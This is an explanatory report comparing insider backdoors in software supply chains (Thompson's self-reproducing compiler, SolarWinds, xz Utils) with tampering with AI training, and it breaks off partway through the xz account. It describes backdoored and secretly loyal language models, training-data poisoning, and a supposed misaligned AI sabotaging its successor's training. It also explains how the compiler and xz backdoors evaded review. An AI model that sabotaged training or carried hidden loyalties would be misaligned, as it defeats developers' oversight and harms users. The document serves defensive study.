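# Insider backdoors in software supply chains as precedents for sabotage of AI training

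## What is being compared, and who counts as an insider?

A backdoor is a hidden function in a program that gives anyone who knows about it access or behaviour the program's owner did not intend. A supply-chain attack targets software through something its makers or users already trust, such as a library, a build server or an update. Much of what engineers believe about supply-chain backdoors comes from three cases. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserted a backdoor into another program and passed on the ability to do so to later copies of itself. In 2020, intruders were found to have been adding malicious code to updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. In 2024, a maintainer of xz Utils, a small and very widely used compression package, was found to have put a backdoor in it.

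Researchers and companies now worry that someone with similar access could tamper with an AI model during its training. The two settings are comparable because in both, people review one thing and run another. Programmers read source code, the text that they and their colleagues write, while computers run a binary, the file of machine instructions that a build produces from that code. AI developers read training code, configuration files and samples of their data, while their customers use weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever controls the build or the training run can change what it produces and leave the reviewed material clean. In AI, harmful material can also go unnoticed in the training dataset itself, where anyone who opened the right file could see it, because the dataset is far too big for anyone to read.

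### How software gets from source to user

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, defines source as whatever people directly wrote or reviewed, and traces a product's history back no further. A programmer submits a change to a repository, a shared store that keeps earlier versions, and in many organisations a colleague reads the change before it goes in. A build server then combines the source with libraries that other people wrote (the program's dependencies) and runs a compiler to turn them into the binary. The compiler is also a program, which someone built with another compiler.

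Next the developer signs the result with a secret cryptographic key and publishes it. Many machines fetch and install updates without anyone looking at them. Users of open-source software often build it themselves, so projects also publish a release tarball, an archive of files to build from. The tarball's contents can differ from those of the public repository.

A signature lets users check that a file came from the key's holder and has not changed since, but not what happened before the signing. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* therefore separates source integrity (the source is what its producer intended, and nobody changed it after acceptance) from build integrity (the package was built from that source by the stated recipe, and nobody changed it between stages). Real attacks have hit both. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that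 redirected funds to the contractor. At Codecov, which makes a software testing tool, attackers used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users downloaded the real one. At SolarWinds, attackers took over the build platform and installed a program that added their code during each build. Review by a second person might have stopped the SushiSwap contractor, but it would not have helped at Codecov or SolarWinds because those attackers did not need to touch the repository.

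Engineers have developed two kinds of evidence about that middle step. A provenance record is a tamper-evident account of what went into an artefact, who made it and how. A reproducible build gives the same binary, bit for bit, to anyone who repeats it from the same source, so a sceptic can rebuild the program and compare the two binaries.

### How a model gets from data to user

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper from Google (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares training a model to building software. The datasets, the training framework and the code that defines the model's architecture are the sources and dependencies, and the model is the package. The comparison is a good starting point, though it makes training seem more orderly than it is.

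The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages: collecting and curating data, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates afterwards. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour with example answers to imitate, preferences between pairs of answers, and rewards for output that a program can check, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and uses them for testing, for restarting after a crash, and as the starting point for the next stage.

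A software build usually amounts to running a script, whereas the weights of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model came from about 56 days of runs, restarts, merges and judgements about which checkpoint to keep. The institute publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow the process in some detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which took nine and a half days on 512 processors and a further 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. The team then did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on data meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and merged the resulting weights. Training on long documents took roughly another day. Post-training took about nine days, and the team ran each of its stages several times under different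 settings.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same disorder more generally, with training often consisting of improvised steps that nobody records in one place. Cleaning and copying can change a dataset's contents without anyone giving it a new version number, and many training libraries let staff load new data or code during a run. They also note that an expert can usually work out what a binary does by taking it apart, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

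Some developers now keep and publish much better records. The Swiss public project described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) releases the weights after each main stage of post-training, together with its code and reproducible versions of its datasets. The paper notes that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights without the data or code behind them. Outsiders get even less for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The two products share one set of weights and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic puts around Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. So testing a model does not necessarily test the filters, instructions and tools used with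 it.

Even without foul play, the model that people examine can differ from the one that others download. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a study of how bias develops in the older OLMo 2 family, reports that in the one-billion-weight version, the hashes (digital fingerprints) of the main released weights differed from those of the checkpoint that, according to the project's own description, should have been the final one. Nothing suggests tampering. The researchers could notice this only because the Allen Institute publishes its intermediate checkpoints.

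A deliberate swap would be more serious. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, suggests that replacing a widely deployed model with a doctored one could be much easier than a sophisticated attack through the training data. Its author suspects that frontier AI companies do not yet reliably prevent this, but gives no evidence about any particular company.

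### Three ways of being inside

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an insider threat as an authorised individual introducing an unauthorised change. The SushiSwap contractor fits that description exactly. A wider definition is more useful for the comparison with AI, one that counts as an insider anyone who acts with a trusted member's access, however they got it.

Thompson was an employee of Bell Labs, the home of Unix, where changing a compiler was part of his ordinary work, and he disclosed the trick himself. The xz maintainer, who went by the name Jia Tan, arrived as a stranger, contributed useful work for more than two years, gained the authority to publish releases, and then planted the backdoor. The SolarWinds attackers never had anyone's trust and instead broke into the company's network and took control of the systems its engineers used for builds.

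Only Thompson was an employee, and he was making a point. None of the three cases involves an employee secretly turning against an employer, which is what most people mean by "insider threat". The xz and SolarWinds cases still bear on that risk because most controls in a pipeline depend on access, not motive. A valid account gives a thief the same access as its owner. Verifying a release's signature shows that a maintainer signed it, but not why. Once Jia Tan could publish releases, and once the intruders held SolarWinds' build machines, the remaining checks had to do the same job as they would against a dishonest engineer. Google (2025) makes the same pairing for AI, warning that a malicious user or an outsider who has compromised internal infrastructure could tamper with a model as it passes from one stage to the next.

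The cases are not interchangeable, however. An intruder has to gain and keep access, which may leave unusual logins and network traffic that an employee at her own desk does not produce. A company able to catch a break-in like the one at SolarWinds might therefore still miss sabotage by its own staff. But an employer can interview, vet and sue the people it hires, while an open-source project may know a contributor only by a username.

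In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "insider" in the narrower sense, to mean employees with legitimate access who act for a foreign intelligence service, out of ideology or because of a personal grievance. They judge states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but accept that the two categories overlap when a state recruits an employee. These are the two analysts' own judgements and are not based on a count of incidents. They are particularly concerned about executives, because a senior leader can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure an internal review. They also point to junior researchers and engineers, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice.

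Some attacks on AI don't require an insider. Anyone can put text on the public web in the hope that a developer will collect it for pre-training, though Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, and they think an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it. Both they and Forethought also consider a misaligned AI system, one that has acquired goals its developers did not intend, as a possible attacker. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successor while helping to build it. It would have much the same access as a member of staff, but the software precedents include no attacker of this kind.

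### Degrading a model and subverting it

Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" more narrowly than its ordinary sense of any deliberate damage. Model sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more costly to run. Model subversion leaves the model capable but embeds behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because the model's scores on standard tests fall. That seems right for a large drop, but a small one would be harder to spot because a developer training a new model does not know exactly how good it would otherwise have been.

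All three software cases resemble subversion. Thompson's compiler still compiled programs, SolarWinds' product still managed networks, and xz still compressed files.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three grades of subversion. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's views, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it lies dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string of letters, or a circumstance, such as signs that the model is working on government code. The most serious is a secret loyalty, where the model covertly works to advance the attacker's interests across many different situations. A backdoored coding assistant might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared, whereas a secretly loyal one would look for opportunities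 to help its principal (the person or group it serves), including ones the attacker had never thought of.

Writers disagree about whether a secret loyalty can have a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe loyalties that require no specific trigger. Forethought counts loyalties with and without triggers, and treats separately a password that only removes a model's safeguards and makes it obey whatever instructions follow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places the cases on a spectrum, from a fixed trigger with a fixed response to loyalty under a wide range of circumstances. The broader usage is more practical because an attacker who wants a loyal model may well prefer one that stays inactive until it receives a password, and the model's hidden purpose is the same either way.

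Lamerton and Roger also used the same small open model and training method to build a fixed-trigger backdoor and a narrow secret loyalty, which they place between the two ends. Fewer than 900 training examples were enough to make the model answer one odd sentence with a declaration of love for a politician every time. For the narrow loyalty, they wanted the model to encourage extreme acts in the politician's favour, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help him if acted on, and to behave normally with everyone else. After training on about 60,000 conversations, the model showed the intended behaviour in roughly 70% of the test conversations meant to bring it out. They say the narrow loyalty was much harder to install because the behaviour is more complex.

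Even this model did not scheme. It gave bad encouragement in certain circumstances, which falls short of the secret loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne fear most. They judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for such loyalty, but they do not expect that to last. In their view, a basic backdoor and a full secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and the same technique may install both. Poisoned data that gives a present-day model a simple bias could therefore make a more capable one scheme, though this is a conjecture about future systems.

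## How did the self-reproducing compiler backdoor work?

Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described the backdoor before Thompson built it. Between March 1972 and June 1973, they tested the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. It was the most secure commercial system at the time. The Air Force had proposed strengthening it, but its maker, Honeywell, at first declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force wanted evidence that it was not.

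Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, called backdoors "trap doors". Most of those they discussed were patches to the system's binary files, which a customer could remove by recompiling everything from source, so they also described one that would survive recompilation. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, as was the PL/I compiler. A doctored compiler could recognise when it was compiling part of the core and insert a trap door. It could also recognise its own source and insert the same changes into the new compiler. Juan Tapiador's blog post *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (3OHA, 2022) reprints the passage, which is only a few sentences long.

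The officers only described the compiler trap door, but they did plant a simpler one. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell recall putting a harmless trap door into the Multics development system at MIT to see whether quality checks would catch it. The checks missed it, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. The report hinted at the trap door, but it was discovered only about a year after the report appeared, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Tom Van Vleck, a Multics developer, writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that nobody ever discovered a backdoor in that model of the machine, but Karger and Schell are the better witnesses because they planted the trap door and checked that it had reached the Pentagon.

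The Pentagon had insisted on receiving all the source code so that it could inspect and recompile the whole system. Van Vleck notes that a doctored PL/I compiler could still have restored the backdoor every time the system was recompiled, unless the Air Force wrote its own compiler from scratch.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson read the Air Force report and built what it described. He explained the trick in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, and the text was published the following August as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). In it, he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

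Thompson began with the old programming puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source exactly. A simple print statement can't do this, because it would have to contain the whole program, including itself. The usual solution stores the program's text as data, with a gap where the data belongs. The program prints the text and fills the gap with a second copy. Thompson pointed out that another program can easily write a self-reproducing program like this, and that the self-reproducing program can carry any amount of extra material, which it also reproduces.

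Thompson next showed that a compiler can contain a fact that its source does not. The C compiler is itself written in C, a language that uses short codes for characters that don't print, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The neat way is to write, in effect, "for `\v`, produce `\v`", but the existing compiler rejects this because it doesn't recognize `\v` yet. So the programmer writes the character's standard code, 11, then compiles the compiler and installs the result. The new compiler recognizes `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on, the compiler binary supplies the 11 whenever it compiles its own source, even though the number no longer appears there. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen, and wrote of having to "train" the compiler.

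The backdoor combines the two tricks. Thompson added code that recognised the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and made the compiled program accept a password of his own as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have spotted this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions when compiling it. This second piece was a self-reproducing program, with the attack on `login` as its extra material. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary and restored the original source. Any compiler built from the clean source with that binary would also contain the backdoor.

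### Running the original code

At a talk in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it, so Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked him for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) explains the program line by line and runs it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The files are dated June 19, 1975, and other evidence puts the work no earlier than June 1974.

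Cox found that the backdoor used plain text substitution, though he had imagined something that analysed a program's structure deep inside the compiler. Thompson's function runs each time the compiler reads a line of source. When it meets the line of `login` that encrypts the password a user has typed, it appends code that accepts "codenih" as the password for any existing account. To find the compiler's own source, it looks for three particular lines in order. It appends a call to itself after one of them, and a call to a routine that writes out the backdoor's entire text after another. The script converts that text into the list of numbers that the program stores as data. Thompson also made the function do nothing when a programmer asked to see the compiler's intermediate output, where the additions would have been visible.

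Exact matching kept the code short, but a programmer who reworded one of those lines would have unknowingly broken the backdoor. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation on defeating this attack, Wheeler (2009) points out that an attacker can guard against such accidents by planting several triggers, so that some keep working when others fail.

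Cox first used a clean compiler to build two new ones. The ordinary source produced a binary of 10,724 bytes, and the source with Thompson's additions produced one of 12,918 bytes, about a fifth larger. He then compiled the ordinary source with each new compiler. The unaltered one produced a 10,724-byte binary again, but the altered one produced a 12,918-byte binary, even though the source contained no backdoor.

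This rebuilt compiler differed from its parent in six bytes, but only because the binary includes the source file's name and Cox had used two different names. After one more rebuild, the files were identical. He installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

### What happened at Bell Labs

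Thompson also tried the backdoor on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, which ran its own Unix systems at another Bell Labs site. Tapiador's post and the "Unix Support Group" event entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) catalogue of supply-chain attacks name the Unix Support Group instead. Cox compared many versions of the story and concluded that it was PWB, which matches the accounts of the people who were there.

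Thompson says he got someone "to steal" the backdoored compiler, in a controlled way, and watched to see whether they would find the backdoor. Douglas McIlroy, another Bell Labs veteran, recalls that somebody at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and took it. John Mashey, who used one of the affected systems, explained that PWB had to fetch the new source and binary together because the compiler was changing so quickly that an old copy could seldom compile the newest source.

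Accounts of what followed conflict. The earliest are two newsgroup posts from November 1982, one by Mashey and one by Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's closest collaborator. Plotnick (1983) retrieved both from an archive for *Need trojan horse info*. Thompson (2021) gave his version on a Unix history mailing list in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, and Linderman (2021) replied in the same thread with his recollection. Wheeler and the security writer Bruce Schneier, who discussed the attack on his blog in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), did not witness the events.

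| Account | What the PWB group noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie, 1982 (in Plotnick) | Not stated | It lasted several months, until someone copied in a binary from another system |
| Mashey, 1982 (in Plotnick) | A name in the binary's list of functions that never appeared in the source | They probably learned the cause only because Thompson had left his files on the research machine |
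| Schneier, 2006 | Nothing, even when they took the binaries apart | Not stated |
| Wheeler, 2009 | Nothing | Not stated |
| Thompson, 2021, and his 2023 talk | The compiler grew by a byte each time they rebuilt it | They broke the self-copying part without finding out what it was |
| Linderman, 2021 | A function name missing from the source, which Larry Wehr found, possibly after seeing the growth | Not stated |
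| Cox, 2023 | The growth | They broke the copying and ended up with a clean compiler |

Mashey, one of the victims, described the discovery a year before Thompson gave his lecture, so the statement that the victims noticed nothing can't be right as it stands. Schneier and Wheeler also report that Thompson had rigged the disassembler, a tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions, to hide the extra code. The program Thompson sent to Cox alters only `login` and the compiler, but that doesn't settle whether he rigged the disassembler, because he did not keep the version that PWB had.

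The compiler's growth and a stray function name could both have exposed the backdoor, and Linderman's recollection connects the two clues. The compiler grew because a bug in Thompson's code added an extra zero byte to the stored text at each rebuild. Cox observes that binaries on that system always had an even length, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second rebuild. Mashey attributed the discovery to Thompson's laziness in making the extra code a separate, named function. A more careful version might have lasted until somebody happened to replace the binary, which is how Ritchie thought the actual backdoor ended.

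It is less clear whether anyone at PWB understood what they had found. In 2021 Thompson was not sure they ever did, and by 2023 he was saying they hadn't. Mashey knew by 1982, but he said he learned of it from files Thompson had left lying around, and elsewhere he has said he overheard Thompson discussing it with a colleague. Most likely, the group noticed something odd in the binary and learned that it was an attack largely because Thompson was careless. The claim that the backdoor was "never detected" is defensible only in the sense that nobody worked out what it was without help.

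The backdoor does not seem to have spread further. The *Jargon File*, a dictionary of hacker slang, repeats a rumour that it reached another company, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Cox rejects this because Thompson's code accepts the special password only for existing accounts, and because Thompson told him the backdoor could not have got there. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever included it, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was acquiring the system around then.

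### Was Thompson's moral right?

Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect them from using untrusted code. He was right that source review alone is not enough. The source that Cox compiled was clean, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the backdoor.

The wider claim, that one can trust only one's own code, is too strong. PWB found clues in the binary's size and its list of names. If Ritchie is right, a copy of the same program from another machine was enough to remove the backdoor. But the group had no systematic way to tell whether a binary matched its source.

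Wheeler explains why several obvious defenses fail. Checking a compiler's binary against its source by hand is impractical because compilers are huge and change constantly. Recompiling everything from source doesn't help if the compiler used is the corrupted one. Someone could build the source with a second compiler and check whether the two binaries behave alike, but no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Switching to an interpreted language moves the problem to the interpreter, which is also a binary.

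Compiler developers commonly check a compiler by rebuilding it with itself until the output stops changing. This finds many honest mistakes but not Thompson's backdoor. Cox's altered compiler passed the check after one extra round of rebuilding.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer had suggested in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler named the method, published a first paper on it in 2005, and generalised and proved it in his 2009 dissertation.

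The tester starts with a suspect compiler binary, A, which its makers say they built by compiling its published source with itself. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile the same source.

1. Compile A's source with A and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler passes this step, but failure tells the tester that the source or the build settings are not the right ones.
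2. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, will differ from A byte for byte because T generates different machine instructions. It should nevertheless behave as A's source prescribes.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, A and B are translations of the same program into different instructions. Given the same input, they should write the same output, just as two calculators with different circuits should both give 4 for 2 + 2. Many people, including several readers who objected under Schneier's post, mistakenly think the method requires two different compilers to produce the same output, which they almost never do.

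Applied to Thompson's compiler, the test would expose the backdoor at the last step. A is the 12,918-byte binary. T has never been exposed to the backdoor, so B, which T built from clean source, doesn't have it either. When B compiles the clean source, it should produce the clean 10,724-byte file, so the comparison with A would fail.

Wheeler's general method also covers compilers that were built by an older version or a different compiler. The tester uses T to compile the source of the parent (the compiler that supposedly built A), then uses the result to compile A's source. Anyone who wants to rule out malicious code then has to read both sources.

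### What the test assumes, and what Wheeler proved

The test depends mainly on three assumptions. T must interpret the source code as the programmers who wrote it intended, which can be a problem if they used non-standard features of the language. The compiler described by the source must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Nothing used in the test, including T, the computer and the comparison tool, may contain hidden code that affects the result, although T can be malicious in other ways without invalidating the test.

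Wheeler stated the argument in first-order logic and used the automated theorem prover Prover9 to derive three results. The main theorem is that if C equals A and the assumptions hold, A corresponds exactly to its source. The second result is that under normal conditions an honest compiler will always pass, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false. This result assumes that A's parent matches its own source. The third result makes the method easier to apply by showing that the parent does match if the compiler that built it translated it accurately.

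The proofs do not show that the assumptions hold in a given case. Wheeler admits that testers will seldom be able to prove that T is free of relevant hidden code, and he says a passed test is more like legal proof than mathematical proof. Repeating the test with other compilers strengthens the case, since an attacker would have had to corrupt all of them in the same way.

A match also doesn't mean that the compiler is harmless, since the source itself may contain malicious code. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives a real example. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect that. It does make reading the source worthwhile again, because a reader can be confident that the binary does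 what the source describes.

### Four test compilers

Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, two small Lisp compilers and GCC, the C compiler that most Linux systems use.

The tcc test failed at first. After a long search, Wheeler traced the mismatch to a bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers and to two bytes of padding that it never set to a fixed value. Neither was malicious. Once he changed the source to avoid both, the files matched.

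Only the Lisp test involved an actual backdoor. A researcher named Goerigk had written a correct compiler and a malicious one. Both compiled an ordinary arithmetic function correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. When Wheeler listed the differences, he found code that checked whether the input was a login program, which a legitimate compiler would not need.

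Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked on a large compiler. He and a colleague first tried to verify the copies that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but gave up because the project had not recorded enough about how it built them. Wheeler then built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it against a compiler from Intel. The test failed at first because GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. After he corrected this, the results matched bit for bit.

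So the method works on an industrial-sized compiler. But Wheeler built the GCC binary that passed specifically for the test, so his experiments give no direct evidence about the copies people were using. They also suggest that a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack, since every mismatch in tcc and GCC had an innocent cause, which could take a lot of work to find. A reproducible build removes most of these causes in advance, so the two techniques complement each other.

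### How an attacker could respond

To beat the test, an attacker has to make one of its assumptions false, most directly by putting the same backdoor into T. Cox stresses that the tester doesn't need to know which of the two compilers is suspicious, because matching results mean either that both are clean or that both contain the same backdoor. The defender has an unusual advantage because an attacker must guess in advance which compilers people will use for checking, while the defender can choose one years after the attack. T only has to compile one program, so it can be slow, old or very simple. A tester could even write T privately and keep it secret.

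One of Schneier's readers objected that two apparently unrelated compilers may share an ancestor, because developers often build the first version of a new compiler with somebody else's. To defeat the test, hidden code from the ancestor would have to survive in both compilers and have the same effect on the source under test. This is unlikely with code like Thompson's, which looked for exact lines of text, but more plausible if the compilers are closely related. Schneier and Wheeler recommend choosing a compiler from another era or platform, with no shared heritage.

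An attacker could instead corrupt the operating system so that it shows the tester a clean file and runs a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer, or treating the operating system as part of the "compiler" and testing everything together. Hardware is harder to check. Thompson warned that a backdoor in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler believes the method could extend to chips in principle, but comparing two chips is far more difficult than comparing two files, and manufacturers often can't legally see the full designs of the components they use.

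### Building from older compilers

A project can also avoid the situation that Thompson exploited, in which the only practical way to build a compiler is with a copy of itself. Go's compiler, for example, has been written in Go since version 1.5, but its developers have always let each version be built with an earlier release. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, which was written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, use that to compile Go 1.6, and so on to the present.

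Modern compilers can be backdoored in the same way. Cox wrote a Go version of Thompson's backdoor that makes a program meant to print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. He installed the backdoored compiler, removed every trace of the backdoor from the source, and rebuilt the compiler with the installed copy. The rebuilt compiler still contained the backdoor. In a University of Oslo thesis, Skrimstad also built a self-replicating attack on the Go compiler. The thesis discusses two real-world compiler attacks, XcodeGhost and W32/Induc.

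Cox argues that a chain of older versions leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in a binary, because the compiler never has to compile itself. This is true of the versions written in Go, but the chain still begins with a C compiler. If that compiler were corrupt, it could in theory insert a backdoor into Go 1.4 that carried through to every later version. A sceptic can check for this by starting the chain from two unrelated C compilers and comparing the final binaries, which amounts to applying diverse double-compiling to the whole chain.

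A backdoor can also enter through the source of any intermediate version. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone puts self-copying code into the source of one version and deletes it from the next. The later source is clean, but its binary inherits the backdoor from the previous version. Reviewers who read only the first and latest versions would miss it, and so would a test that used an old release of the same compiler as its independent check. Catching it requires either reviewing every change or testing each release with an unrelated compiler before anyone builds with it.

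The Go team has published programs that rebuild and verify its tools. It used them to check one version of the copy that Ubuntu distributes, and did not need to run Ubuntu to do so. But Cox writes that almost nobody checks that the binaries people download match the source, even for open-source systems, and that programmers routinely run code from strangers without reading it. An attacker therefore has much easier options than a self-reproducing compiler backdoor.

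## How did a maintainer put a backdoor into xz?

In February and March 2024, the maintainer known as Jia Tan published two releases of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux servers. The backdoor did not need a doctored compiler. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it by accident about five weeks after the first release. He disclosed it the next day in a post to a security mailing list (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

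Other programs can use the compression code in XZ Utils through a library called liblzma. XZ Utils comes with nearly every Linux distribution (an operating system, such as Debian or Fedora, assembled from thousands of separate projects). Lasse Collin, a volunteer in Finland, had maintained it since 2009, mostly alone.

### Pressure on a lone volunteer

Jia Tan's first patch, on October 29, 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. A second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, sees nothing wrong, even in hindsight, with either patch or those that followed over the next few months. Jia Tan was also building a reputation elsewhere. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of three software supply-chain incidents, mentions patches to another project, libarchive.

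Collin accepted the first of Jia Tan's changes in February 2022. In April, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. In May, another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Over the next few weeks, both urged Collin to hand over control. Kumar wrote that "the current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry about the mental health issues, but "the community desires more". On June 29, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

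The accounts were probably fake. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) studied the project's mailing list and 1,020 of its commits (recorded changes to the repository). Eight new people appeared on the list during this phase, and six of them were active there only then. The study found no direct link between the suspicious accounts and Jia Tan.

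Cox thinks the pressure worked. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) gives the same account, and adds that Collin is not to blame because "this is a systems problem". But Collin had already suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan in his first reply to Ens on May 19, before the harshest messages arrived. He had too little time and one capable helper, so the complaints may only have sped up a handover that would have happened anyway. Collin could say more about this than anyone, but by August 2026 he had not finished his promised article on how the backdoor got into the releases.

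Jia Tan had commit access, the right to change the repository directly, by December 30, 2022. Accounts of Jia Tan's first release differ. Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022, and Cox in March 2023, when Jia Tan tagged version 5.4.2. According to Collin's review notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Jia Tan signed the tag, a label in the repository, while Collin built and signed the tarball that people downloaded. Jia Tan made the tarballs for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin later checked them all and found nothing malicious.

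### Changes that looked harmless

Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux found that most of it was documentation and translation, and that only eight commits were malicious. Collin was also reading what Jia Tan wrote. His notes record that he fixed a memory leak, reverted some changes, and accepted additions he thought useless because Jia Tan kept insisting. But he never reviewed the folder of settings for GitHub, the site that hosted the project.

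Some of the changes gave Jia Tan more control. In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the xz web page to GitHub, where Collin no longer had sole control of it. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's page of facts about the incident, Jia Tan never had access to the main website or the project's older repository server.

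The most important preparation came from another account, named "Hans Jansen". In June 2023, it was used to send patches that made xz use indirect functions, or ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The change made xz slightly faster on some processors, but it also let code in liblzma run very early in a program's startup, which the backdoor would need. Collin reworked the patches, and Jia Tan merged the result. Two weeks later, Jia Tan switched ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying it conflicted with one of the testing tools.

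Either change could have been innocent, and Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were part of the attack. But the Jansen account returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and Cox found no other trace of Jansen online. A coincidence seems unlikely.

In February 2024, Jia Tan also added a stray full stop to a build file. It broke the test for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do if someone takes it over, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. The full stop was visible in the repository, which lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed it. Landlock protects the xz command and not liblzma, so Jia Tan seems to have been preparing for something besides the main attack, though nobody has established what.

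### Hiding the code in two places

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added two compressed files containing the backdoor's code to a folder of test data in the repository. A compression library needs strange and damaged files to check that it handles them properly. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the folder's README already explained that many of these files had been made by hand, byte by byte, so that "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". A reviewer could see that Jia Tan had added two files but had no practical way to read them. Most data used to train AI models is also impractical to read, because there is so much of it.

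The files did nothing by themselves. The script that activated them was in the release tarballs but never in the repository. Like many Unix projects, xz uses Autoconf to adapt its build to each computer. The scripts Autoconf generates and their helper files normally go only into the tarball, so nobody expects it to match the repository exactly. Jia Tan's tarballs contained an altered copy of one standard helper, `build-to-host.m4`, with a higher version number and a newer copyright date. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, calls the alterations fairly plausible, "in case anyone thought to check".

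The parts worked together as follows:

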